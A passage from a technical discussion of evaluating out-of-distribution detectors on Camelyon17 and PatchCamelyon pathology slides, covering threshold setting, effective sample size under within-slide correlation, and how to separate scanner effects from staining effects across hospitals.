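| Tune without the test hospital | Only for detectors that need no OOD examples | Yes |
| Set the threshold on ID slides | Yes, but on few slides | Yes |
| Calculate slide-level intervals | Yes | Yes |
| Run both control tests | Yes | Yes |
| Report patch accuracy at the new hospital | Yes | Yes, on ten outlined slides for each added hospital |
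| Separate scanner from stain | No | Partly |

If researchers train only on Nijmegen's slides, about 34 of the 54 validation slides are likely to come from there. The top 5% of those is fewer than two slides, so a single odd slide could move the threshold. The test set provides more data, but if the correlation *r* between patches from the same slide is 0.1, its 32,768 patches carry about as much information as 1,250 independent ones.

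Patches from the added hospitals would have to go through the same steps as PatchCamelyon's, including the fourfold reduction in resolution and the preference for normal patches that look like tumour. Otherwise a detector could separate the groups by how the patches were processed or selected. Cutting new patches from all five hospitals in the same way would be simpler. Another simpler option is to use Camelyon17-WILDS, which already has patches from all five in a similar format, and rotate the held-out hospital instead of keeping the dataset's fixed split. With ten slides per hospital, each hospital's confidence interval would still be wide.

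Camelyon17 also allows a limited test of a new laboratory without a new scanner model, because Nijmegen scanned the slides from Canisius-Wilhelmina and Rijnstate. If a detector fitted only to Nijmegen's own slides flagged those from the other two hospitals, it would probably be responding to differences in staining, tissue handling or patients, but Camelyon17 can't be used to tell which.
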